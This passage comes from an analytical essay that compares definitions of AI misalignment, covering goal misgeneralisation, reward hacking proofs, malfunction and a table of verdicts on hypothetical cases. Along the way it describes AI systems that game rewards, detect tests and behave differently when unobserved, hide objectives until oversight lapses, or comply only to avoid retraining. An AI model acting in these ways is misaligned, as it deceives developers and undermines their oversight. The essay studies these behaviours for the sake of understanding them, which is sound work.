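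An experiment with another video game raises the same problem for a trained network. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

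Some agents picked up the coin anyway because it happened to be in their way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. That small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand end and kept jumping there indefinitely, with the coin behind it.

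This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. In Langosco and colleagues' definition, the agent is trained on the intended reward *R* but behaves in a new setting as if it were maximising a different reward *R′*. To make "as if" precise, they compare how probable the agent's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the first probability is higher on average but the agent earns little of *R*. An agent that got stuck on the first obstacle would not meet this definition.

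Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming by whether the specification was correct. The boat's designers rewarded the wrong thing, whereas CoinRun's designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. They also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task, and that its behaviour amount to performing some other task well. They do not require it to represent a goal or want anything.

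One reply to Fodor's objection is to look at what caused the reward to decide whether the coin agent was for getting coins or for running right. Running right earned nothing by itself, and an agent that reached the end of a level with no coin in it would have got no reward. On this reading, the agent's function was to get the coin, and it failed in the new levels. That makes it different from the boat, which did what training selected it to do. Its failure looks more like that of the freezer in the cold garage, since only its surroundings had changed.

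The reply is a good one about the whole agent, but it is less clear what it implies about the agent's parts. Training may have preserved some part of the network because it sent the character to the right, and that part still does so when the coin is elsewhere. The agent could then fail at what it was selected for while each of its parts performed its function.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, it is harder to tell from causes what the agent was for. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the runs where it did not have to cross the red line to get there. Training had never included a yellow gem or a red line, so selection by reward does not settle whether the agent was for finding yellow things or for finding lines. Langosco and colleagues therefore rely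 on the designers' intention, and call the result goal misgeneralisation only on the condition that the agent was meant to collect lines.

Developers can sometimes remove the ambiguity by varying the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. Nobody can do the same with frogs by rerunning their evolution with a few harmless specks of dirt added. But the new training produces a different agent with a different history, so it can't show what the original agent was for. *CoinRun* also reports that an agent trained by another method learned to go for the coin although it was rewarded only in levels with the coin at the right. Those rewards were compatible with both aims, and the difference came from the learning method.

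An agent can learn the wrong aim even when that aim and the right one don't coincide perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues built a small game in which agents earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. Some agents trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their training contained the information needed to learn the right aim, since they had eaten apples and had never earned a point for a shield. The selected-effects account fits this case fairly well. Training favoured collecting shields because they prevented losses, which they no longer do once the monsters are gone.

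### Truth and approval

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. They argue that a model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements when raters score its answers for truthfulness. If so, a model that gives a false answer fails to perform one of its functions, even if that answer was the most likely continuation of the text. The model can have this function however rarely it succeeds, just as a prey animal's alarm response can be for detecting predators even if most of its alarms are false.

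Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that training on ratings is relatively marginal. Most of a model's impressive abilities come from pretraining, so he finds it odd that this late adjustment should be what connects its statements to the world. He may be right about the abilities, but a model's functions need not come from the same stage of training. For example, a few minutes of grinding can turn a strip of steel into a knife. Goldstein and Levinstein think pretraining may already favour keeping track of the world, because a network with some grasp of physics will be better at predicting a physics textbook.

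The more serious difficulty is that raters can only reward statements they believe, so when they are wrong, training rewards convincing mistakes. If we decide what the coin agent was for by asking what caused its reward, we should also say that the chatbot is for winning approval, and that it is working properly when it produces a persuasive falsehood.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that answers the raters approved were rewarded only because approval was supposed to indicate truth. The raters were told to look for truthful answers, and a mistaken rating did not follow that instruction. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the network's function depend on what the developers told the raters to do. The selected-effects account must then appeal to the designers' intention to show that false answers are failures.

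### The comparison with mental disorder

Psychiatrists also need to distinguish what has gone wrong in a person from what merely causes trouble. In the early 1990s Jerome Wakefield proposed that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction, meaning that some mechanism in the mind fails to perform the function for which evolution selected it, and the failure harms the person by the standards of their society. Grief is painful, but it is not a disorder if the mind is responding to loss as it evolved to. A failure that harms nobody is not a disorder either. Garson describes the approach as controversial, partly because there are other ways to define dysfunction.

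Under Wakefield's definition, a trait can do great harm without being a disorder. A strong taste for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce. It now contributes to illness in places where sugar is cheap, although the taste works as it always did. Langosco and colleagues use a similar example to explain goal misgeneralisation. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people mostly pursue things that used to go with having descendants, such as food and love.

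The coin agent fits this comparison well if we regard running to the right as the disposition that training selected. That disposition worked in the original levels and stopped working when the surroundings changed. The agent would have no disorder by Wakefield's test, and neither would many AI systems that researchers call misaligned.

The boat fits less well because its surroundings never changed. It circled in the same lagoon where it had learned to circle. A closer biological case is the cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick is healthy, and its behaviour harms only others. Wakefield's definition concerns harm to the person who has the disorder, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly worry about harm to everyone around it. Being healthy in Wakefield's sense therefore doesn't rule out the harm they worry about.

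Medicine also has no counterpart to the designer. Nobody chose what natural selection would favour, so a doctor can't complain that it favoured the wrong thing. Developers choose the score a network is trained on, and they can choose it badly. Someone who says the boat was working properly is right that it did what the score rewarded, but leaves out that the developers wanted it to race.

A second process of selection can complicate both cases. When the patch comes off the kitten's eye, most cells in the visual part of its brain still do not respond to that eye. This looks like a dysfunction if we consider only what evolution selected the visual system to do, but the surviving connections are doing exactly what allowed them to displace their rivals. Garson warns that something which looks dysfunctional by one history of selection may be functional by another.

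Language models have at least two such histories. Pretraining may favour repeating a popular myth about the Great Wall of China, because the myth appears in so much text, while later training on truthfulness discourages it. Unlike the kitten's brain, the model has developers, who added the later stage to correct the results of the first. That is a reason to judge the model by the later stage.

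## Definitions of "misaligned" tested on hard cases

The definitions of "misaligned" in use rarely mention functions, so knowing what a network is for does not settle whether it is misaligned. Some definitions depend on what the system is trying to do, some on what it knew, and some only on how it behaves. Even in a simple case, such as a chess program that loses, the system is misaligned under some definitions but not others.

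### Trying and failing

Suppose a programmer wants a chess program that wins, but writes a simple one that loses even to mediocre players. The program is just bad at chess. In every position it picks the move it rates most highly, and nothing suggests that it has any goal other than winning.

On Daniel Filan's podcast, Paul Christiano gave a definition that fits this judgement (Filan and Christiano, 2021). A system is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", and misaligned if it isn't. The chess program is therefore aligned. So is a shopping assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly thinks its owner would prefer them to pears, since it is still trying to get what its owner wants. Christiano's typical example of a misaligned system is one that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, whereas humanity wants to flourish.

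Under this definition, a system can be misaligned without a fault, because training could go exactly to plan and still produce a system that is trying to do something else. A fault is also not enough to make a system misaligned. If a bug makes the chess program miscount its pieces, the program is still trying to win.

Christiano's definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) is a proposal for dividing up the research, so it isn't refuted by the fact that people often use "alignment" more broadly. He had no strong view on whether "alignment" was the right name for the problem he defined, but he wanted some name for it so that researchers could keep it separate from other problems, such as understanding what people want.

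"Trying" can be understood in a modest sense that does not require a mind, based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In this sense, a system has a goal if saying so helps people to predict, understand or control what it does. That usually helps when the system heads for the same result from many starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. For example, a chess program's next move is easier to predict if we suppose that it wants to capture the queen. A system is then misaligned if it has goals, in this minimal sense, that its designers would not be happy for it to have. This view is much more permissive than Butlin's account, on which a model trained only to predict text has no goals. On the minimal view, such a model has the goal of completing text accurately.

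The minimal view makes it harder to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Suppose the chess program keeps giving up its queen to win a pawn. We could say that its goal is to win but it badly misjudges the value of its pieces, or that its goal is to capture pawns. The second description might predict its moves better. But if its blunders vary from game to game, which researchers call incoherence, the first description is better. So whether a failure counts as incapacity or misalignment may depend on how regular it is.

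Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), a blog post from a company that makes testing tools for self-driving cars, draws a similar line. It describes a hypothetical future medical system that fails to diagnose a rare disease because the disease was absent from its training, and calls this a bug but not a misalignment. That is a little hard to reconcile with the post's own definition, on which an aligned system "reliably does what its principals actually intend" (its principals are the people it works for), since a hospital certainly intends the system to find rare diseases. The verdict makes sense only because a further clause requires the system to pursue the intended objective and not merely the metric it was given. The medical system was pursuing the right objective but lacked the knowledge to achieve it.

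Other researchers count incapacity as misalignment. Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts of alignment. Under the first, Task Reliability, a system is misaligned if any of its outputs is worse in some way than the most competent output possible. The losing chess program is then misaligned, and so is any other that plays imperfectly.

Jha and colleagues find that a good deal of published research uses this concept, extreme as it sounds. Some papers speak of aligning a language model by making it less prone to make things up, or of aligning a vision model so that it describes pictures accurately. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, said that language models were not aligned with their users because they could be untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful. A model can be unhelpful just because it doesn't know the answer.

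This broad usage is a problem because a system that can't do a task needs a different remedy from one that is pursuing something else. More training on chess will help the losing program, but making a system more capable could make matters worse if it is working against its developers. Jha and colleagues point out that even reducing false statements, which looks like progress by the standard of Task Reliability, may worry people whose main concern is an AI takeover, because it makes the system more competent. This seems a good reason to keep a separate word for incapacity, whatever "misaligned" ends up meaning.

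### What the system knew

A system can also cause harm because nobody told it something important. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, gives the example of a system that makes a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, but the system has no way of knowing where the user is. In another example, a system running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

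Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes. They consider a system misaligned when it "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". The losing chess program is not misaligned on this definition either. It harms nobody, and they attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information.

"Knowingly" has an unusually wide meaning here. In the more precise version of the definition, a system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not approve of. An intrinsic reason is anything the system could in principle predict, so it must lie in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the reason into words; it is enough that researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to detect it. The funeral is an extrinsic reason because nobody had given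 the system that fact about its surroundings.

Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned if it rejects too many loan applications from a minority group because part of its network responds to group membership. The system has no plan to hurt anyone and, in the everyday sense, doesn't know it is doing wrong. They also count as misaligned a trading system that was rewarded for making money and penalised only when it was caught insider trading. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud.

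This wide meaning lets people call a network misaligned without working out what it really believes. But it makes "knowingly" a misleading summary, and Shah and colleagues say they chose the word for simplicity and brevity. The wide meaning also blurs the line between misalignment and mistakes. Their real example of a mistake is an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and seriously suggested adding glue to a pizza to make the cheese stick. Unlike the funeral, the sarcasm was in text the system had processed, so a probe might well have found some trace of it in the network. The bad advice would then have had an intrinsic reason.

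Shah and colleagues could reply that a system that can't recognise sarcasm can't predict that its advice is a joke, so the reason was not intrinsic. That is fair, but the verdict then depends on an experiment that people rarely run before deciding what to call an error. Their definition works well when the system lacks information but less well when it lacks an ability, because a missing ability is a fact about the system itself.

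Their definition can apply to a system that hasn't malfunctioned, although it seems at first to require a fault. They divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a bad reward, and "flawed model cognition" from other causes, but admit that the two may not be clearly separable. Raters who prefer answers that match their own views can encourage flattery without breaking any instruction, which is an error in the training's design that can occur without any particular step having to fail.

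Shah and colleagues also say that examining the model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned on a given input, because the causes of misalignment lie in the model and not in the setting where people use it. But their own definition depends on the developer's intent, so this can't be quite right. If two companies trained identical models, and only one of them wanted its model to flatter customers, the same harmful flattery would be misaligned only in the model whose developer didn't want it.

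Shah and colleagues' definition has a practical purpose, which is to group risks by the measures that would reduce them. For mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system in stages and checking its actions before they take effect. For misalignment, they treat the AI as a possible adversary and borrow methods from computer security. These methods suit a system that might hide what it is doing. But the biased loan system hides nothing, and comparing its decisions for similar applicants would probably expose the problem. So their category of misalignment is wider than its purpose requires.

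### Misalignment as a kind of malfunction

Bengio and colleagues, who list loss of control among malfunctions, define misalignment in several slightly different ways. In one passage, a misaligned system has "a propensity to exhibit behaviours that conflict with the intentions of" its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. In another, it has goals that conflict with those intentions. Their glossary defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities against human intentions, values or norms.

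The chess program is misaligned on the first wording, because it regularly loses and its programmer did not intend that. It is not misaligned on the second, because its goal is the right one, or on the third, because its problem is a lack of capability.

The only real case Bengio and colleagues describe in detail fits the first wording best. An early version of a chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot misaligned in the sense that it "produced outputs no one intended". Taken literally, that phrase would cover almost every error an AI system makes, including the invented legal citations they discuss separately under reliability.

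Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, with incorrect, harmful or disruptive results. A system that acts on goals its developer never wanted will usually malfunction in this sense. But a system that conflicts only with society's intentions may be operating as its developer intended. The same is true of a system that somebody deliberately builds to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues mention this as one way control could be lost, and they discuss it under the heading of malfunctions, although it would not be a malfunction by their own definition.

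*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more explicit. It divides malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction". A system is misaligned if its goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers, deployers or other people intended. In a pure malfunction, the system stops working as intended for some other reason, such as a software failure.

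Stix and colleagues take their example of a pure malfunction from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. Users found a few nonsense words that produced bizarre replies. When someone asked what one of these words referred to, the model explained the meaning of "distribute". They attribute this to the word being so rare that the model had never used it. No obvious goal would explain the reply, so they have good grounds for not calling it misaligned. But the model had never learned to handle the word, so the reply was not a breakdown of something that had once worked.

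The same reply could be classified differently under Google DeepMind's definition. The model and its training caused the reply, and the designers would presumably not have endorsed it. If the reply had harmfully misled someone, and a probe could have picked out the unfamiliar word, the reply might count as misaligned.

Stix and colleagues state most clearly that misalignment is a malfunction, but they don't argue for it. They say they chose their categories to reconcile two documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that loss of control may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values, and the International AI Safety Report lists loss of control under malfunctions. Making misalignment a kind of malfunction satisfies both. This is a sensible way to organize the terms, but it doesn't show that something has broken in every misaligned system. For example,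 one cause of misalignment they list is goal misspecification, in which the system does what its designers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing.

"Malfunction" here means little more than a departure from what people intended, about as broad a meaning as in the car industry's ISO 26262 standard. Stix and colleagues also claim that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. With a meaning this broad, the claim is close to true by definition, except when somebody wants control to be lost.

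Their distinction is still useful because it implies that solving the alignment problem would not by itself make it safe to put an AI system in charge of a power station. Even if researchers found a way to give AI systems exactly the right goals, pure malfunctions could still happen, and it would be very hard to prove in advance that they wouldn't.

### Bugs and unforeseen combinations

Foretellix's post treats bugs and misalignments as partly overlapping groups. In one of its hypothetical cases, a medical system marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this raises its reward and nobody has said that it shouldn't. This is both a misalignment and a specification bug. In another, the system is careful when a doctor is present and cuts corners otherwise. Doctors were mostly present for severe cases during training, so the system learned to be careful around doctors instead of with severe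 illness. Engineers could expose this by testing the system on severe cases with no doctor present.

The most extreme case is a system with a hidden objective that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Foretellix counts this as a misalignment but not as a bug, because it calls a failure bug-like when engineers can find it by testing and then fix it, often by improving the specification. Testing stops working when the system adapts to the tests. The label therefore depends on how hard the problem is to detect. Something may still have gone wrong in training, since the hidden objective could have come from the same sort of faulty reward as the "resolved" symptoms.

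Some of the cases in between are hard to classify under a definition that depends on knowledge. One is a system that prescribes an overpriced treatment because its reward favors doing so, but sincerely gives a reasonable medical justification. According to the post, there may not always be a fact about what such a model "knew". Shah and colleagues could still call it misaligned, since the reward's influence is present in the training process. Their broad meaning of "knowingly" is most useful in cases like this.

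A navigation app, which is mostly ordinary software, is a harder test case. Suppose a company changes its app to slightly favor routes with fewer turns, account for collisions reported on social media, steer drivers more firmly away from expected congestion, and show fewer alternative routes. The company tests the changes separately, and most users like them.

One icy day, seven collisions happen within half an hour on the road out of a ski resort. The app diverts drivers onto a county road, whose capacity it lists as 400 vehicles an hour. But it applies this limit to each collision separately, so it can divert up to 2,800 vehicles an hour. The county road has no phone signal, so the app gets no data about the growing jam. In two hours it sends 5,000 vehicles that way. The jam is 14 miles long, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

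On Christiano's definition, the app is not misaligned, because it was trying to get drivers home quickly. Stix and colleagues would probably call this a pure malfunction for the same reason. By Foretellix's definition, it looks like both a misalignment and a bug, because the app kept to the limit it was given but the company wanted a limit on total traffic.

Google DeepMind's definition counts the missing phone signal as an extrinsic reason, like the funeral, but not the excess traffic, because the app had all the figures it needed to add up its own diversions. One could therefore call the app partly mistaken and partly misaligned, but an engineer who already knew that the limit applied to each collision separately would learn nothing from this. The incident was a design error, and "misaligned" adds little to that description. As in Leveson's chemical plant, a sensible rule caused trouble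 in an unusual situation.

### Whose wishes count

A recommender that maximises clicks, as its owner wishes, is aligned on any definition based on the developer's intent, however much time its users waste. But under Jha and colleagues' second concept, Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the context where people use it, "create, perpetuate, or exacerbate undesirable societal trends". A recommender that makes people more addicted or more polarised would be misaligned on this definition.

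This concept requires no fault in the system. Jha and colleagues say that such failures can come from developers' moral blind spots, careless deployment or deliberate wrongdoing. Applying the concept means judging the model together with the people and institutions around it, whereas Shah and colleagues judge only the model. The same recommender might do no harm in a catalogue of sheet music but a lot of harm in a feed of political news.

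This definition may make "misaligned" too broad. Slot machines perpetuate gambling addiction, but few people would call them misaligned. If every product with bad social effects counts, "misaligned" means roughly the same as "harmful". Jha and colleagues note that people do not always describe these concerns as alignment problems, and perhaps they don't need to.

A malicious developer is a more extreme case. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines a system called CritIs, which is designed to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Terrorists use it to disrupt essential services. CritIs may never malfunction, and the harm comes from it working as intended. Baum measures a system's safety by how well it avoids harmful malfunctions in the uses its makers intended and could foresee, so CritIs could be perfectly safe by this measure.

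Most people would hesitate to call such a system safe. Baum answers that safety and ethics are separate questions, and that building ethics into the meaning of "safe" would make both harder to ask. The word "safe" still seems badly chosen, since people who ask whether a machine is safe usually want to know whether it will hurt them. But the distinction also applies to alignment, because CritIs matches its developers' wishes perfectly while conflicting with nearly everyone else's.

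CritIs also falls outside all four of Shah and colleagues' risk areas. Its harm does not go against the developer's intent, so it is neither misalignment nor misuse, which they define as a user causing harm against that intent. It is not a mistake, because the system has the relevant information. The fourth area, structural risk, covers harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. Better controls on CritIs might well have prevented this one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive, and a company planning for its own products may reasonably leave out the possibility that it is itself malicious.

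Christiano's definition has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify who "you" are. CritIs is trying to do what the terrorists want, so it is aligned with them. But Christiano's paperclip example compares the system with humanity as a whole, and CritIs's goals certainly conflict with humanity's.

Letting morality decide every case would not help. In another of Baum's stories, philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into every robot. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. According to the theory, the robot should help those in greatest need, so it has gone to build wells and hand out medical supplies. The robot is behaving morally, but it has not done what the family asked.

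Baum concludes that people should state the aim of alignment, such as safety, ethics or legality. They should also say whether the requirement covers only the outcome or also how the system achieves it. A robot that shoplifted the right groceries would meet a requirement about the outcome but not one about the method. A third choice is whether to align the system with one person or a group.

Much of the disagreement about the recommender and CritIs goes away once people state the target. They still disagree about which target to assume when a speaker leaves it out.

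### Good behaviour under constraint

A person may do what you want because they share your aims or because you have power over them. The same could be true of an AI system. Suppose a company's system would send customers' data to an outside server if it could, but it does nothing wrong because the company has cut off its internet access and checks every command it issues.

The system is misaligned by Christiano's definition, since it is not trying to do what the company wants. Jha and colleagues' third concept, Takeover Avoidance, was made for this sort of case. Under it, a system is misaligned if "the model optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". People who use this concept worry that a capable system with such an objective would have a reason to hide it until nobody could interfere. Task Reliability, by contrast, depends only on the system's measurable behaviour, which is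 faultless here. The system would therefore start to count as misaligned on the day somebody restored the internet connection, although the model had not changed, which is a serious weakness of the concept, at least in this case.

Bengio and colleagues can call the constrained system misaligned because their definition refers to a propensity. A system can be disposed to leak data even when it has no opportunity, just as a wine glass is fragile even when wrapped in paper. Stix and colleagues would presumably also call the system misaligned, because its goals are wrong. However, they assume that wrong goals lead to wrong actions, and here the constraints prevent those actions.

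Taken literally, Google DeepMind's definition doesn't count this system as misaligned, because it requires a system to cause harm and this one causes none. But Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access controls because these can limit harm "even if the model is misaligned", so they evidently think a model can be misaligned before it has harmed anyone. The definition could be revised to call a system misaligned if it would knowingly cause harm without the constraints, which is probably what they mean. However, a claim about what a system would do takes more evidence to support than a claim about what it did.

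Under the minimal notion of a goal, we can say that the system has a hidden goal only if this helps us predict something, such as what the system will do when an engineer accidentally leaves a connection open. If no change in its situation would ever change its behaviour, then on this view the hidden goal doesn't exist.

Threats are a harder case than locks. A clerk who hates the company but works carefully for fear of being fired is still trying to do what the manager wants, and so is a contractor who cares only about the fee. If alignment requires only trying, a system that obeys only to avoid being retrained is aligned for as long as the threat lasts. It is not aligned if its underlying goals must match as well. Someone who plans to remove the threat one day should prefer the second definition.

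### The verdicts compared

The table applies each definition to the seven cases. "Yes" means the system is misaligned. The table assumes that the constrained system would do harm if it could. The funeral joke is uncertain under Foretellix's definition because one could blame a gap in the specification, which didn't tell the system to ask about the occasion first. Takeover Avoidance might count the recommender as misaligned if it changes people's tastes to get more clicks.

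| Definition | Losing chess program | Funeral joke | Nonsense word | Navigation app | Click recommender | Malicious developer's system | Constrained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and Christiano: what it is trying to do | No | No | No | No | No, for its owner | No, for its developer | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues: knowingly causing harm | No | No | Perhaps, if harmful | Partly | No | No | Yes, as they use the word |
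| Bengio and colleagues: conflicting propensity | Depends on wording | No | Depends on wording | Depends on wording | Yes, for society | Yes, for society | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues: deviating goals | No | No | No, pure malfunction | No, pure malfunction | No, for its owner | No, for its developer | Yes |
| Foretellix: intended objective | No, a bug | Perhaps | No, a bug | Probably | No | No | Yes |
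| Jha and colleagues: Task Reliability | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jha and colleagues: Social Judiciousness | No | No | No | Only if it became a trend | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jha and colleagues: Takeover Avoidance | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

The disagreements in the first four columns are mostly about whether a system must have a wrong goal, or some kind of knowledge, to be misaligned. Definitions that require neither will count incapacity and bad luck as misalignment. The disagreements in the next two columns depend on the choice of target. These two sources of disagreement are independent, so agreeing on a target would not settle the case of the nonsense word, nor would agreeing that goals matter settle the case of the recommender.

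On most of the definitions in the table, a system can be misaligned without malfunctioning, and a malfunction doesn't necessarily make it misaligned. The recommender and CritIs both work as their makers intended, yet under several definitions they can be misaligned. Something clearly went wrong with the nonsense word and the navigation app, but under several definitions neither is misaligned.

Stix and colleagues are the exception, since they count every misaligned system as malfunctioning. But even they do not require any part of the system or its training to have failed. On their account, a system that learned the wrong goal from a badly chosen reward would be malfunctioning even if every part of the training process had met its specification.

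Under definitions based on the developer's intent, misalignment always involves something going wrong in a weaker sense, because the developers did not get the system they wanted and one can say that their plan was at fault. How much of a criticism this is depends on whether a better plan was available, as with Floridi and colleagues' petrol cars. If no known training method would have produced the system the developers wanted, their system could be misaligned even though they made no avoidable error.

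## Is misalignment the default outcome of training for results?

It would be unfair to blame developers for a misaligned system if training for results normally produces one. Many researchers believe that it does, unless someone takes special steps to prevent it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever developers can score is a proxy for what they want.
2. Training favours whatever raises the score.
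3. Some ways of raising the score do not serve the developers' aim.
4. So, without special effort, the trained system will depart from that aim.

The premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because a system could raise its score in bad ways but training may not lead it to them, or may reinforce good ways instead. A tutor paid according to her pupils' exam marks could steal the exam paper, but she may find it easier to teach. In reinforcement learning, a strategy that the system never tries can't earn a reward. Much of the dispute is about whether training will lead systems to the bad strategies and reinforce them over the good ones.

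"Default" is also ambiguous. It can mean that most systems trained for results turn out misaligned, that we should expect misalignment unless someone takes countermeasures, or that misalignment is unavoidable. Weeds are the default in a garden only in the second sense. They grow if nobody removes them, but most gardens are not overgrown, and gardeners can keep weeds down, although perhaps never eliminate them.

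The numbered argument supports at most the claim about countermeasures. Experience also gives that claim some support. Developers often find that the score they first chose rewards the wrong thing, and they need several rounds of correction. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human ratings partly to stop it from making things up, but early versions still made things up. Collected examples of failed training are not a random sample, however, so several researchers have tried to make progress with mathematics.

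### Scores that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but can mention only some of them to a robot. Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature eventually means having less of another. The paper's example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the community's well-being (D). The true value is A + B + C + D. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring that A² + B² + C² + D² be at most 100.

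Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only A + B. Suppose that A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. The score starts at 2 and the true value at 16. As the recommender shifts attention towards A and B, the score and the true value both rise until all four features equal 5. The score is then 10 and the true value is at its maximum of 20. Further optimisation raises the score but lowers the true value. The score peaks at about 14.1 when C and D have fallen to zero, and the true value is then also about 14.1, which is below its starting value of 16.

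Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles down, every feature the score leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. That level may be tolerable. But their main theorem shows that optimising any incomplete score eventually takes the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

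The word "eventually" matters because the theorem is about a robot that pursues one fixed score forever while nobody intervenes. Stopping the recommender halfway would have given the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the robot keeps the unmentioned features at their starting levels, every gain in a suitable score is a real gain. If people revise the score often enough, and the robot doesn't waste resources, they can make each step an improvement. Under some further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The theorem therefore supports the claim about countermeasures, but the remedies count against the claim that misalignment is unavoidable. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to hold fixed a long list of features that nobody has written down.

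A score can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can reach a valuable final goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 points and the agent can reach it about once in 100 steps, for an average of 10 points a step. If the designers also give 50 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward, for each step spent at a halfway stage that is useful only for reaching the goal, the agent earns most by staying there and never reaching the goal. A person who keeps collecting qualifications and never applies for a job makes a similar mistake.

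### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines what it would take for an incomplete score to be safe. The score, or proxy, is hackable if it ranks one policy (a complete way of behaving) above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. If there is no such pair, raising the score can never lower the true reward.

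Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, this proxy is unhackable, because any choice of rooms that scores higher is at least as good for the owner. If the robot gets a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

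This assumes that the robot always makes the same choice. If it can choose at random, even the safe proxy becomes unsafe. Always cleaning just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning just the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner, so switching to it raises the proxy score while leaving the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. If a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward scores all policies equally. Roughly, this is because a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for everything the system might do, each weighted by how often the system does it. Each set of rewards therefore has a direction in which behaviour improves.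 If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some change in behaviour will increase expected reward under one and reduce it under the other. The problem remains even among policies that score nearly as high as possible.

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists when a system has only a finite list of policies to choose from. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem by excluding one degenerate case. It also describes a related problem, in which an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of the world may prefer the worse of two policies even if its reward is perfect. This is almost impossible to rule out when the set of policies is large.

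Unhackability is such a demanding standard that we learn little when a proxy fails it. A score for washing dishes is hackable if the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change, since that would score badly and do a great deal of good. Skalse and colleagues make much the same point, and warn that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains. This definition, which is much closer to what people fear, requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward to begin with. The proxy then counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as the one developers started from.

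In experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. That rate is high enough to justify precautions, but we can't infer from it how common hacking is among the rewards developers use, because Pan and colleagues wrote theirs to study the problem. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues thought that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

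### Values that are nearly right

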